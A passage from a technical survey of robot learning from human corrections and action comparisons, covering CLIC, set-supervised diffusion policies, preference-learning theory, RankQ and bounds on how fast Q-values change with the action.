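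In one real-robot test of CLIC, the robot had to catch a ball, which required quick coordination, while the labeller corrected either the arm or the hand. In a second, it poured marbles, in place of water, into a bowl, which required controlling the container's position and tilt. In the third, Insert-T, it pushed a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one, a long task with several good ways to proceed. CLIC learned all three tasks, but these tests provide less evidence about pairwise losses than the simulated comparisons do.

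*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives a more direct comparison on Insert-T. It trains a diffusion policy on balls instead of exact actions. The policy plans 16 actions at a time, each with its own ball. A diffusion policy can generate actions but can't readily calculate how probable they are, so the program can't compute CLIC's loss directly. Instead, the policy generates plans, and after each refinement step the program replaces any action outside its ball with the labeller's action. The policy then learns to imitate the finished plans.

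A person gave 50 demonstrations and then corrected the robot for 40 episodes. These are the successes in 40 trials at each level of difficulty:

| Training data and difficulty | Set-supervised | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, medium | 23 | 18 |
| Demonstrations, hard | 0 | 0 |
| With corrections, medium | 39 | 35 |
| With corrections, hard | 35 | 23 |

Both methods learned from the same data, but the person had been correcting the set-supervised policy, so the rejected actions were that policy's own mistakes. This may have given the set-supervised method an advantage.

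In a second task, assembling a small round table, both methods succeeded more often with 30 demonstrations plus corrections than with 60 demonstrations, although the amount of data was similar. The corrections mostly covered the steps where the robot tended to fail, while 41 percent of the demonstration time went to tightening parts, where the robot seldom failed.

Sets also helped a little with demonstrations, where the person rejects nothing. The program invents a rejected action at a fixed distance from the person's action to set the ball's radius. The set-supervised policy still succeeded about 10 percentage points more often in table assembly, so part of the benefit of sets comes from loosening the target rather than from knowing which action the person rejected. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) loosen the target without any corrections. They assume that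 an imperfect teacher has a simple policy in mind, and adjust the demonstrations towards a policy that explains their overall pattern.

### A second test of a pairwise loss

Li, Chen and colleagues also tested another pairwise loss, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which comes from language model training. It is a logistic loss on how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred action relative to that of the rejected one. They added it to the behaviour cloning loss of a diffusion policy and tested it on four simulated tasks with camera images: pushing a T-shaped block, fitting a square nut over a peg, moving a can and lifting an object with two arms.

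A program compared the robot's action with the best one every second step. If they differed by more than 0.05, it took control for 32 steps. Each method trained for 296 episodes in each of three runs. The average success rates were:

| Method | Accurate corrections | Noisy corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Set-supervised diffusion | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| Diffusion Policy | 87.8% | 71.1% |
| Diffusion Policy with DPO | 69.1% | 62.1% |
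| CLIC | 77.2% | 60.6% |

With accurate corrections, adding DPO to behaviour cloning made no difference to pushing the block, but it reduced success with the nut from 95.1 to 68.9 percent and with two arms from 93.4 to 51.8 percent. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a comparison leaves most of the space of 16-step plans unconstrained. That can't be the whole explanation, because the behaviour cloning loss still constrained that space and did much better alone, so the DPO loss must have worked against it. DPO keeps pushing the policy away from the rejected plan after the preferred one is already ahead. If the two plans are close together, this can push the policy past the preferred one. A hinge loss or a smaller weight might do less harm.

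With noisy corrections, CLIC had earlier beaten Diffusion Policy by more than 55 percentage points, but in this table it is about 10 points behind. Here CLIC chose one action at a time while Diffusion Policy planned 16, and CLIC had to control absolute positions from camera images. Energy-based policies are also hard to train stably. The advantage of sets over exact targets shows up more reliably when both methods use the same kind of policy. With noise, the set-supervised diffusion policy dropped about 5 points and the ordinary one about 17.

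However, the researchers knew which labels were noisy, and set r to 0.6 for those and 0.1 for the accurate ones. They report similar results over a wide range of r, but poor results when r is very small and the labels are noisy, or when r is very large and the labels are accurate.

Even the larger balls often exclude the best action. In each dimension, the noise had a standard deviation of half the robot's error, up to a limit of 0.04. If an action has ten dimensions and the robot's error is between 0.05 and 0.08, the noisy label is typically one and a half times as far from the best action as the robot's action was. A ball with r = 0.6 then almost never contains the best action. The policy still learned well, probably because large corrections were more accurate and random errors in different directions partly cancelled out. So sets can be useful even when they don't meet the conditions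 for convergence.

### How far the objection reaches

Proxy Value Propagation is an unusual representative of pairwise losses because it uses fixed targets instead of a margin and was designed for a critic with a separate actor. Most of its success in driving depended on its temporal-difference loss, so how an adapted version handles that loss may matter as much as the pairs. Its failure on three of four tasks shows that this loss is a poor way to train an energy-based policy, but not that comparisons are too weak for continuous actions.

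The DPO results make the broader claim more plausible, because the loss, policy and tasks were all different. But both tests come from one group, which has a competing method, and both use simulated labellers and policies flexible enough to satisfy a comparison in unhelpful ways. Predictive Preference Learning, from a different group, also supports the objection, since it rarely succeeded without its behaviour cloning term. With that term, it beat behaviour cloning by a wide margin, so the added term can determine what the comparison does not. ICoPro instead avoids the problem by requiring the labeller's action to beat every other action on a short list.

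For a Gaussian policy, a pairwise loss is equivalent to a half-space, so the objection is only that one half-space is large. A direct test would train a Gaussian policy and an energy-based policy on the same corrections, each once with a hinge loss on the pairs and once with CLIC's sets. If the pairwise loss failed only for the energy-based policy, the cause would be the policy's flexibility rather than the comparison.

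## What theory says a set of comparisons can determine

CLIC and the pairwise losses draw different conclusions from the same correction. How much a set of comparisons can reveal in principle depends on how the labeller arrives at the answers. The main theoretical results for single actions assume that the labeller knows Q*, the Q-values of the best policy, and prefers action a₁ to action a₀ in state s with probability

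σ(Q*(s, a₁) − Q*(s, a₀))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). An action that is better by 1 wins 73 percent of the time, and one that is better by 0.1 wins 52.5 percent of the time.

### Gaps but not values

Suppose steering left is worth 6.4 and going straight is worth 5.4. The labeller prefers left 73 percent of the time, and would do the same if the values were 1 and 0. Adding any function b(s) of the state to Q* changes no probability, because it cancels:

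[Q*(s, a₁) + b(s)] − [Q*(s, a₀) + b(s)] = Q*(s, a₁) − Q*(s, a₀)

Comparisons within a state can therefore determine action gaps but not how good the state is. That is enough to find the best action.

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching result for policies trained with SAC's bonus for randomness, again with weight λ. A policy π* is optimal exactly when its Q-values have the form λ ln π*(a|s) + b(s), for some function b. Multiplied by λ, the policy's log-probabilities therefore give the gaps between actions' Q-values in each state but not b(s), so a loss on log-probabilities can work without a critic.

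The temporal-difference loss determines the critic's level in each state, which the comparisons leave open. Adding a function b to the critic changes its estimate by b(s) and the target by γb(s′), so the loss changes unless b(s) = γb(s′). If the recording includes steps from every state and γ is below 1, the only bounded function that satisfies this equality at every step is b = 0.

Suppose the recorded driver steered 6 degrees left, and the reward and the next state's value give that action a target of 6.4. If comparisons show that steering 25 degrees is worse by 3, its value must be 3.4, even though no car has tried it. Using the two losses together can correct an overestimate that the recording alone could not.

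This works only if both losses use the same units. Real labellers may be more or less consistent than the model assumes, and their answers determine only the gap multiplied by their consistency. Zhu and colleagues note that the model can include a scaling factor, but set it to 1. If the labeller is twice as consistent as this assumes, the estimated gap is 6 instead of 3, and 25 degrees seems to be worth 0.4. The critic still orders the actions correctly, but its values are wrong. The two losses must also refer to the same policy, but an actor-critic method estimates the Q-values of its current policy instead of Q*.

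### What the coverage matrix measures

Zhu and colleagues assume that Q* is linear: each action in each state has a known list of d features φ(s, a), and its value is the sum of the features multiplied by unknown weights θ. They measure what the labels cover with the matrix

Σ = average of [φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀)][φ(s, a₁) − φ(s, a₀)]ᵀ

For any direction v in feature space, vᵀΣv is the average squared difference between the compared actions in that direction. If the features are steering and braking, and both actions in every pair brake equally hard, the diagonal entry of Σ for braking is zero. The labels then contain no information about braking, however many there are.

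With n labels, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) in the directions that Σ covers, so quadrupling the number of labels halves it. The error can remain large in directions that Σ doesn't cover.

An estimate that is good on average can still produce a bad policy if some actions are rarely compared. The usual estimate minimises the logistic loss. For one-step decisions, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which picking the action with the highest estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however many labels there are. Extra labels may not help because they may all go to pairs whose order is already clear. Suppose the labeller has compared 2 and 6 degrees thousands of times but 25 degrees only once, and preferred 25 by mistake. More comparisons between 2 and 6 degrees won't correct that mistake.

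Their remedy is a pessimistic learner, which chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of the weights that fit the labels reasonably well. In the four-action problem, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Pessimism needs a reference point because comparisons determine only differences between values. If two actions have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them reveals the second feature's weight but not the first's. Each action's value is then uncertain even if the difference between the two values is well known. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty relative to a reference, such as the most common features in the data.

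Pessimism is harder when actions have later consequences. The learner needs a lower bound on each candidate policy's value, and that value depends on the policy's own Q-values, but the comparisons constrain only Q*. Zhu and colleagues can therefore guarantee a good policy from comparisons based on Q* only if Σ covers every direction well.

### Partial coverage and small gaps

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) avoids that requirement and allows general function classes such as neural networks. It estimates the *advantage*, which is Q*(s, a) minus the value of the best action in s, so the unknown function of the state cancels. The policy then takes the action with the highest estimated advantage.

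The coverage condition concerns only the states that the best policy visits. The data must include those states, and in them one of the compared actions must sometimes be the best, while the other must range over all the available actions. Suppose those states make up a tenth of the data, in the right proportions. If the first action is the best half the time and the second is random, the coverage coefficient is at most 10 × 2 × 1 = 20. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to this coefficient.

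Takeovers don't easily meet this condition, because the second action is always the agent's own proposal. The bound on the loss also grows with the number of actions, so a continuous steering angle would first have to be replaced with a finite list of angles.

The other condition, called a *soft margin*, limits how often gaps are small. For any action and any size x, the best policy must encounter a gap between 0 and x with probability at most (x/x₀)ᵏ. Exact ties don't count, since either action is then fine. A larger k means fewer close decisions. With x₀ = 1 and logarithmic factors left out, the guarantee works like this:

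| Condition | How often an action's gap is below 0.1 | Labels needed to cut the loss to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | at most 10% | 1,000 times as many |
| k = 2 | at most 1% | 100 times as many |
| No gap below 1 | never | 10 times as many |

The analysis also gives a reason to compare single actions rather than trajectories. Large differences are hard to measure from choices because the labeller almost never picks the worse option. This happens about once in 22,000 answers if the two options differ by 10, and once in 163,000 if they differ by 12. The number of labels in the guarantee therefore grows with 1/σ′(x)², where σ′ is the slope of σ and x is the largest difference the labeller may face. This factor is about 26 for differences of up to 1 and 485 million for differences of up to 10. These are worst-case figures, but the total rewards of two long drives can easily differ by 10,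 while the effect of one steering angle is usually much smaller.

Trajectories are also harder to cover. If the best policy takes each of ten steps twice as often as the data does, it can produce a given trajectory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering the individual steps isn't enough when people compare whole trajectories. Comparing single actions avoids this problem, but the labeller then has to anticipate what follows each action.

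### How many labels a gap needs

In *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen and Tan (2024) study how quickly the expected loss falls in one fixed problem. With enough labels, it is at most

exp(−n/(CH))

where C is a constant and H measures how hard the problem is. H is proportional to 1/gap² for the hardest action to rule out, and also grows when the data compare that action with the best one only indirectly. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on H in general, apart from the constant.

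Their model uses linear rewards for a single choice. If Q* is linear, it can replace the reward in the same formulas, which then describe how quickly a learner finds the best action in each state. Their own extension to sequences of actions compares rewards rather than Q* values and requires known transition probabilities.

An indirect comparison of two actions adds the estimated gaps from direct comparisons that link them. Suppose 6 degrees beats 2 degrees in 73 percent of answers, and 10 degrees beats 6 in 62 percent. The estimated gaps are ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99 and ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. They add up to a gap of 1.48 between 10 and 2 degrees, so 10 should beat 2 in 82 percent of answers. When several chains of comparisons link two actions, Chen and Tan's algorithm weights the compared pairs to make the estimated gap as precise as possible. If no combination of the compared feature differences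 gives the feature difference between two actions, no algorithm is guaranteed to find the better one, even with unlimited labels.

The simplest case has one state and two actions, and the learner picks the action that wins more comparisons. These are the numbers of labels needed for a given chance of picking the better one:

| Gap | One label is right | 95% chance | 99% chance | 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
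| 1 | 73% | 11 | 23 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,080 | about 2,160 | about 3,820 |

A gap one tenth as large needs roughly 100 times as many labels. For a gap of either size, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of labels, so each further tenfold reduction in that chance takes roughly the same number of extra labels.

But mistakes also cause smaller losses when the gap is small. With 11 labels, the learner picks the worse action about 5 percent of the time if the gap is 1, for an average loss of 0.048. If the gap is 0.1, it picks the worse action 43 percent of the time but loses only 0.043 on average. This explains why worst-case results give a rate of 1/√n instead of an exponential one. For any number of labels n, there is a problem with a gap of around 1/√n, which is too small to detect reliably, so the average loss is also around 1/√n.

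### The margin in the problem and the margin in the loss

The margin in these results is a gap between true Q-values, which nobody can choose. Raising the margin set in a hinge loss, such as ICoPro's 0.05, therefore doesn't make the labels more informative.

The logistic and hinge losses also behave differently when labels disagree. Suppose the labeller answers the same question many times and prefers 6 degrees to 2 degrees in 52.5 percent of cases. The average logistic loss is lowest when the critic's gap is ln(0.525/0.475) = 0.1, the true gap. The average hinge loss is lowest when the gap equals the margin, for any percentage above 50. A margin of 1 therefore exaggerates small gaps and reduces a true gap of 3 to 1.

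A model trained with a hinge loss can therefore learn which of two actions ranks higher without learning the size of the gap between them. The guarantees above rely on estimating how often each action wins, so they don't directly apply to hinge losses. In a system with a reward, the temporal-difference loss has to determine the size of the gap, which it can do only if the recording contains both actions.

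### When scores are available

If the labeller gives scores, the learner can still choose to fit only the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study when this provably helps. They assume each score is the sum of a part that depends on the action and a disturbance that depends only on the state.

Suppose fog lowers every score by 20, but the model has no feature for fog. In clear weather, a steering angle of 6 degrees scores 60 and one of 2 degrees scores 55. In fog, they score 40 and 35. If the data mostly contain 6 degrees in clear weather and 2 degrees in fog, a fit to the scores themselves attributes most of the 25-point difference to the steering angle. A fit to the differences within each state gives 5, because the effect of fog cancels, just as b(s) does in the choice model.

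For a finite set of candidate functions, Lee and colleagues prove an error bound for each method. The bound for fitting the scores includes an error term, caused by the disturbance, that more data doesn't reduce. The bound for pairwise fitting doesn't have this term. A large disturbance can still loosen the pairwise bound by making the scores larger, but this effect shrinks as the number of scores grows. They also construct a problem in which pairwise fitting almost certainly finds the best policy as the number of states grows, while fitting the scores very probably chooses a worse one.

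For linear functions, neither fitting the scores nor fitting pairwise differences is always better. Taking differences discards the information in how scores vary between states. In a simulation with 200 states and eight actions in each, the actions within a state rarely differed in the one feature that mattered. Fitting the scores worked better without any disturbance, but pairwise fitting became better as the disturbance grew.

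They also scored language model answers with three reward models. With at least 64 scored answers per prompt, pairwise fitting chose better answers under all three. With 512, it reduced the average loss by 10 to 24 percent. These methods fit the size of each difference, which a comparison doesn't reveal. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same tradeoff holds for the logistic loss.

### Judging relative to the current policy

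All the guarantees for comparisons of actions assume that the labeller judges by Q*, regardless of what the agent is currently doing. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people's ratings depend on what the learner did before. Workers on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares, and rated each step from −50 to 50. The dog followed a script in which it either crossed the green squares, took a detour or took the best route in the first two episodes, and always took the detour in the third.

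People seemed to reward improvement. The first step of the third episode was the same for everyone, but it got an average rating of 9.8 from people who had seen the dog cross the green squares, −18.3 from those who had seen the detour and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues model a rating as the advantage of the action under the current policy π, Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), where Vπ(s) is the average value of the actions the policy chooses in state s. Suppose steering by 2, 4 and 6 degrees has Q-values of 4, 5 and 6 respectively. Steering by 4 degrees gets a rating of 1 when the policy steers by 2 degrees, but −1 once the policy has learned to steer by 6. A rating stored early in training would then reward an action that the labeller would now rate negatively.

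Their algorithm, COACH, avoids this by using recent feedback on the current policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback equals this advantage. The proof relies on the advantage averaging zero over the policy's own actions, so feedback on later steps doesn't distort the credit for earlier ones. In off-policy data, another policy chose the actions, so the advantage may not average zero over them.

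Comparisons are less sensitive than ratings to what the policy currently does. Vπ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when a labeller compares two of them. In the example with three angles, 4 degrees is better than 2 and worse than 6 whatever the policy currently does in that state.

The effect of the policy's later actions doesn't cancel. In the earlier example of the lorry, waiting is worth 5, and overtaking is worth 8 if an expert drives afterwards but 0 if the recorded driver does. A person watching a beginner correctly prefers waiting, but should prefer overtaking once the agent can do it safely. If a replay buffer keeps both labels, they contradict each other, although both were right when the person gave them.

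### Attaching the policy to each label

Cho and colleagues propose Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), which compares segments of behaviour and stores the policy that produced each one along with the preference label. It assumes that people prefer segments with less *regret*. Regret is the value of the best policy in a state minus the Q-value of the action taken there, assuming the segment's own policy continues afterwards.

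An earlier method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), treats every segment as if the best policy would take over when it ends. Suppose an expert driver earns a return of 20 by going through one state, while a weaker driver does better going through another and earns 10. Without labels showing which policy produced each segment, the learner may model the conflicting preferences as the result of chance in the environment instead of a difference in skill.

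Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks. P-IQL, another method in the comparison, first learns a reward from the preferences and then trains a policy on it. The average success rates were:

| Data | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar policies, all pairs compared | 50.9% | 62.7% | 68.2% |
| Similar policies, one comparison per segment | 51.1% | 68.7% | 71.7% |
| Mixed policies, all pairs compared | 34.1% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
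| Mixed policies, one comparison per segment | 40.4% | 57.8% | 66.2% |

PPL's lead over CPL was larger on the mixed data, as the explanation predicts. However, the labels came from a program that preferred segments with less estimated regret, as PPL assumes people do.

The policy that produced a recorded segment is often unknown. PPL can then assume a policy that always takes the actions shown in the segment. This assumption worked nearly as well as the true policy labels when the segments came from similar policies, but much worse when they came from a mix of policies, which is when the labels matter most.

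For comparisons of single actions, the useful label would be the policy the person expected the agent to follow afterwards. That policy could be the version of the agent they had been watching, but nobody can infer it from the recorded actions alone.

### Random and systematic errors

Some wrong labels only make learning slower. If the labeller presses the wrong button in a share e of cases, the better action wins with probability

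e + (1 − 2e)σ(gap)

If each label is flipped with probability e, the better action is still more likely to be preferred as long as e is below one half, so the majority is right given enough labels. With a gap of 0.1 and e = 0.25, reaching a 95 percent chance of the right choice takes about 4,330 labels, compared with 1,080 when no labels are flipped. A learner that doesn't know e will underestimate the gap, but will still order the actions correctly given enough labels.

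If the labeller's error is systematic, however, more data makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer. Suppose 6 degrees is better than 2 degrees by 0.1, but the labeller always undervalues 6 degrees by 0.3. The labeller then prefers 2 degrees in 55 percent of comparisons. With 11 labels, the majority is wrong 63 percent of the time, and with 1,080, more than 99.9 percent of the time.

If the labeller undervalues every action in a state by the same amount, the error cancels when those actions are compared. Only errors that favour one action over another do harm, such as a supervisor's habit of braking too hard at every takeover. Using several labellers helps only if they don't all have the same bias.

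The labels alone can't reveal a labeller's habitual bias, because an unbiased labeller with a different Q* would produce the same answers. Reward data can reveal the bias, but only if the recording shows what followed each of the two actions.

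## RankQ and the cases where nearby actions differ in value

RankQ needs no human labeller, so a labeller's habits can't bias its comparisons. A program checks whether each recorded attempt at a task succeeded. RankQ then generates alternatives to the actions in the successful attempts and ranks them as worse. Choi and Xu use these comparisons to train a robot's policy on recorded attempts and then improve it through practice. But the comparisons can be wrong, because they rely on the assumption that actions get worse with distance from a successful one.

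### Comparisons made from noise

For each step of a successful attempt, with recorded action a, RankQ creates four alternatives:

- a slightly perturbed action, a + ε
- a more strongly perturbed action, a + 2ε
- a random action from anywhere in the allowed range
- an action recorded in an unrelated state.

Actions range from −1 to 1, and the noise ε is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15. For the car, one standard deviation is 4.5 degrees of steering. Both perturbed actions use the same ε, so a + 2ε is in the same direction from a as a + ε, but twice as far away.

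In a successful attempt, RankQ ranks the recorded action a above all four alternatives, a + ε above a + 2ε, and a + 2ε above the random action. In a failed attempt, it only ranks the recorded action above a random one. Each comparison adds a logistic loss that shrinks as the preferred action's Q-value increases relative to the other's. The critic minimises the sum of these losses plus the usual temporal-difference loss. Two weights set the influence of successful and failed attempts, and both are 1 in most experiments.

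Suppose the car steered 6 degrees left in a successful attempt, and ε is 3 degrees left. The random angle is 20 degrees right, and the angle from an unrelated state is 15 degrees right. The critic assigns a value of 7.0 to 6 degrees left, 6.5 to 9 degrees left, 6.8 to 12 degrees left, 3.0 to the random angle and 4.0 to the unrelated one.

| Preferred angle | Rejected angle | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
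| 6 left | 9 left | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 6 left | 12 left | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 6 left | 20 right (random) | 4.0 | 0.02 |
| 6 left | 15 right (unrelated) | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| 9 left | 12 left | −0.3 | 0.85 |
| 12 left | 20 right (random) | 3.8 | 0.02 |

Most of the loss comes from angles close to the recorded one, where the critic's values differ least. The temporal-difference loss fits only the value of the recorded angle, 6 degrees, so the critic can satisfy the comparisons by lowering its values for the other angles.

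Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) also lowers the values of actions outside the recording, but it favours every recorded action, including those from failed attempts. A later version, Cal-QL, stops lowering a value once it reaches that of a reference policy, but it still favours recorded actions from failed attempts. This matters when most of the recorded attempts are failures.

### How good is the defence of the ordering?

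Choi and Xu accept that nearby actions can lead to very different behaviour, and they do not prove a link between a correct ranking and a better policy. They defend the ordering by arguing that it only has to be right on average, that the logistic loss becomes small once the critic satisfies a comparison, and that the temporal-difference loss can correct mistakes.

The small loss helps less than it seems to, because a wrong comparison pushes the critic hardest when the critic ranks the two actions correctly. The push fades only after the critic has learned the wrong ranking. The temporal-difference loss can directly correct only the values of actions that the robot has carried out. While the robot learns from the recording alone, it has tried none of the perturbed actions, and afterwards it may avoid those whose values RankQ has wrongly lowered.

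The argument about averages is stronger, particularly for actions made up of many numbers. Suppose value falls off equally in all directions and the recorded action is 0.5 away from the best one. If the action is a single steering angle, half of all perturbations go towards the best angle, so half of RankQ's comparisons with them are wrong. For Choi and Xu's robot arm, an action consists of four movements of seven numbers each, and the noise changes all 28 numbers. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 per number, so its typical length is 0.15 × √28 = 0.79. Noise of that length brings the action closer to the best one only if its component in that direction exceeds about 0.63, which is more than four standard deviations. Almost every perturbation therefore makes the action worse, even though the recorded action was far from the best.

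This calculation assumes that nearer is better. It also doesn't help with successful attempts that contain bad actions. If a robot fumbles a grasp and succeeds on the second try, RankQ ranks the fumble above its alternatives.

### Results with little data

The main experiments started from a vision-language-action model that could already do three simulated tasks some of the time. It made 200 attempts at each, and all but one of the methods trained on this recording before the robot practised for another 800 attempts. These are the average success rates over three training runs:

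| Task | Original model | RankQ, recording only | RankQ, after practice | Best method without RankQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot onto plate | 73.5% | 89.7% | 93.0% | 83.5% |
| Cube stacking | 24.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% | 29.7% |
| Spoon into bowl | 20.5% | 47.8% | 80.0% | 39.3% |

RankQ beat the second-best method on each task by an average of 38.2 percentage points. The second-best method was different on each of the three tasks, so RankQ's average lead over any single method was larger. In cube stacking, most of RankQ's improvement came from training on recorded attempts, about four in five of which had failed, before any practice. Training on the same recorded attempts with CQL or Cal-QL lowered the success rate to below 9 percent.

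The comparisons also had to continue during practice. When Choi and Xu used ordinary SAC for that stage instead, the average success rate in cube stacking ended at 33 percent, and results differed greatly between runs.

RankQ's lead was smaller on D4RL, the set of simulated tasks that Yang and colleagues used to test Offline-with-Action-Preferences. In the two large mazes, it reached 91.2 and 84.7 percent, compared with 82.8 and 74.0 percent for the next best methods. On the other five tasks, it came within about 2 points of the best result. For the mazes, Choi and Xu raised the weight on successful attempts from 1 to 20 because successful steps made up less than 5 percent of a typical batch.

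### Stacking real cubes

For the real robot, the researchers trained in simulation with more data and varied scenery. The recording had 800 attempts, only about 64 of them successful. RankQ ended 13.7 points above Cal-QL in simulation and finished the task in just over 8 seconds instead of 10.5. They then tested four policies on a real arm, with 72 starting positions each, for 288 trials in all:

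| Policy | Successes out of 72 | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31 | 43.1% | 14.8 s |
| Cal-QL | 61 | 84.7% | 14.8 s |
| RankQ, 40% of training | 64 | 88.9% | 13.0 s |
| RankQ, full training | 61 | 84.7% | 12.3 s |

The rise from 43.1 to 88.9 percent shows that the training transferred well to a real robot, but it is little evidence that ranking itself helped. The best RankQ policy beat Cal-QL by only three trials, though it had a clearer advantage in speed.

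The fully trained policy had learned to save time by dropping the cube from a height. Simulated cubes hardly bounced, but real ones did, so the researchers also tested a version from before the policy learned to do this. They made the gripper less likely to open for both RankQ policies, but kept the normal setting for the other two policies, which did worse with a similar change.

### Which comparisons help?

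Choi and Xu removed parts of the ranking in the low-data version of cube stacking. The robot did worse without the comparisons involving perturbed actions, and its success rate fell sharply without the actions from unrelated states. Removing the random actions had little effect. Two modified versions of CQL, one with a smoother loss and one that used only successful attempts, stayed near the original model's level, so the gain seems to come from the choice of comparisons.

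The comparisons with actions from unrelated states teach the critic that an action has to suit the state, and they don't depend on distance. To test the ordering by distance on D4RL, the researchers removed the comparisons that rank a + ε above a + 2ε and a + 2ε above a random action. This clearly hurt performance in one of the large mazes and on a task where a robot hand had to move a ball, but made little difference on the other five tasks. Doubling the noise also hurt performance in that maze.

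Choi and Xu found that critics trained with CQL and Cal-QL also learned to value successful actions above all four kinds of alternative, though more slowly. They take this as further evidence that the ranking captures something real. But both methods lower the values of random actions and of the policy's own actions by design, so part of the agreement is built in. Choi and Xu also didn't test whether these critics valued a + ε above a + 2ε, the part of the ranking that depends on distance.

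### When is the slope of Q bounded?

The bounded-rate assumption is a natural place to begin testing the link between distance and value. If Q can jump between two almost identical actions, a comparison may reveal nothing about the actions next to them. Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, derive a limit on the slope of Q from three constants:

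- L_R limits how fast the reward changes with the state and action.
- L_P limits how fast the next state changes with the state and action.
- L_π limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state.

If γL_P(1 + L_π) is below 1, the Q-value changes by at most

L_R/(1 − γL_P(1 + L_π))

for each unit of change in the action.

If one action changes by 1 unit, the reward changes by at most L_R and the next state by at most L_P. The policy's next action then changes by at most L_πL_P, so the next state and action together differ by up to L_P(1 + L_π). After discounting, the bound on the reward difference is multiplied by γL_P(1 + L_π) at each step. Adding up these bounds over all steps gives the formula.

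With γ = 0.99, L_P = 1 and L_π = 0.5, the factor is 0.99 × 1 × 1.5 = 1.485, so the possible difference grows by almost half at each step. The sum reaches 105 times L_R after 10 steps and about 5,600 times L_R after 20, so there is no limit on the slope. Keeping the factor below 1 at the same γ and L_P would require L_π below about 0.01, which means a policy whose actions barely change with the state.

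*Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) calls this condition "very demanding and often unrealistic". It requires heavy discounting, an environment in which different states converge by themselves, or a policy that barely depends on the state.

However, Q isn't necessarily steep when the condition fails, as Rachelson and Lagoudakis point out. Let s be a car's position across a road, with the middle at 0 and the edges at −1 and 1. In each step the car moves sideways by a, so the next state is s + a unless it reaches an edge, and the penalty is its distance from the middle. One policy moves the car halfway back to the middle, so a = −0.5s. Another moves it the same distance outward, so a = 0.5s. Both have L_P = 1 and L_π = 0.5.

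Under the policy that steers back, any deviation halves at each step, and Q changes by at most 1.96 per unit of action. Under the policy that steers outwards, the deviation grows until the car reaches the edge. A car that starts in the middle and stays there incurs no penalty, but if its first action moves it 0.001 to the side, its total penalty is about 85 out of a possible 99. The condition depends on how strongly a policy reacts but not on whether its reaction corrects the error, so it gives the same result for both policies.

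Maran and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for cases where the condition fails. The difference between two Q-values is then at most a constant times the distance between the actions raised to a power, which can be anything below

−ln γ/ln(L_P(1 + L_π))

In the example, the exponent is 0.025, so bringing two actions a thousand times closer together lowers the limit on their difference in value by only about 16 percent.

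### How far a known preference reaches

A bounded slope can't rank two actions, but it can show how far a known ranking extends. If one action beats another by a gap Δ in some state, and Q changes by at most L per unit, both values can change by at most Lρ in a state at distance ρ. The better action therefore stays ahead up to a distance of

Δ/(2L)

Rachelson and Lagoudakis call this the influence radius. For example, if L is 10 per metre and the value of steering left is 1 higher than that of going straight, the preference still holds when the car is within 5 cm of its original position. If the gap is 0.05, it holds only within 2.5 mm. Predictive Preference Learning copies preferences to states much further away, without this guarantee. A comparison doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a labeller's answer alone isn't enough to calculate the radius.

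### A bounded slope does not make nearer actions better

Suppose an action has two parts, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and its value is

Q = −(x² + 100y²)

This function is shaped like an upside-down bowl stretched along x, with the best action at (0, 0). Its slope never exceeds about 200. Errors in y matter much more than errors in x, just as moving a plug sideways matters more than moving it along the socket's axis.

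A labeller correctly prefers the action (1, 0), which is worth −1, to (0, 0.5), which is worth −25. But the best action is 1 away from the preferred action and only 0.5 away from the rejected one. The half-space CLIC would draw from this comparison consists of the actions (x, y) with 2x − y ≥ 0.75, so it excludes the best action.

How much harm this does depends on where the policy ends up. The best action in the half-space, at about (0.37, 0), has a value of −0.14, so excluding (0, 0) loses very little value. But a Gaussian policy that starts at the losing action and moves straight towards the winner reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.25), where the value is −6.5. There the comparison stops helping, and other corrections have to move the policy the rest of the way.

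Measuring y in units a tenth as large would make the bowl round, and nearer actions would then always be better. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on how one measures distance. For the car, someone would have to decide how many degrees of steering count as much as a given pressure on the brake, and the right number is different on icy roads than on dry ones.

RankQ is less vulnerable here than a half-space, because a + ε and a + 2ε lie in the same direction. If the recorded action is the best one and the value is shaped like such a bowl, moving further from that action in any fixed direction lowers the value, however stretched the bowl is. But the random action can lie in a different direction, so the ranking can be wrong. If the recorded action is (0, 0), RankQ might rank (0, 0.3), worth −9, above a random action of (0.9, 0.1), worth about −1.8.

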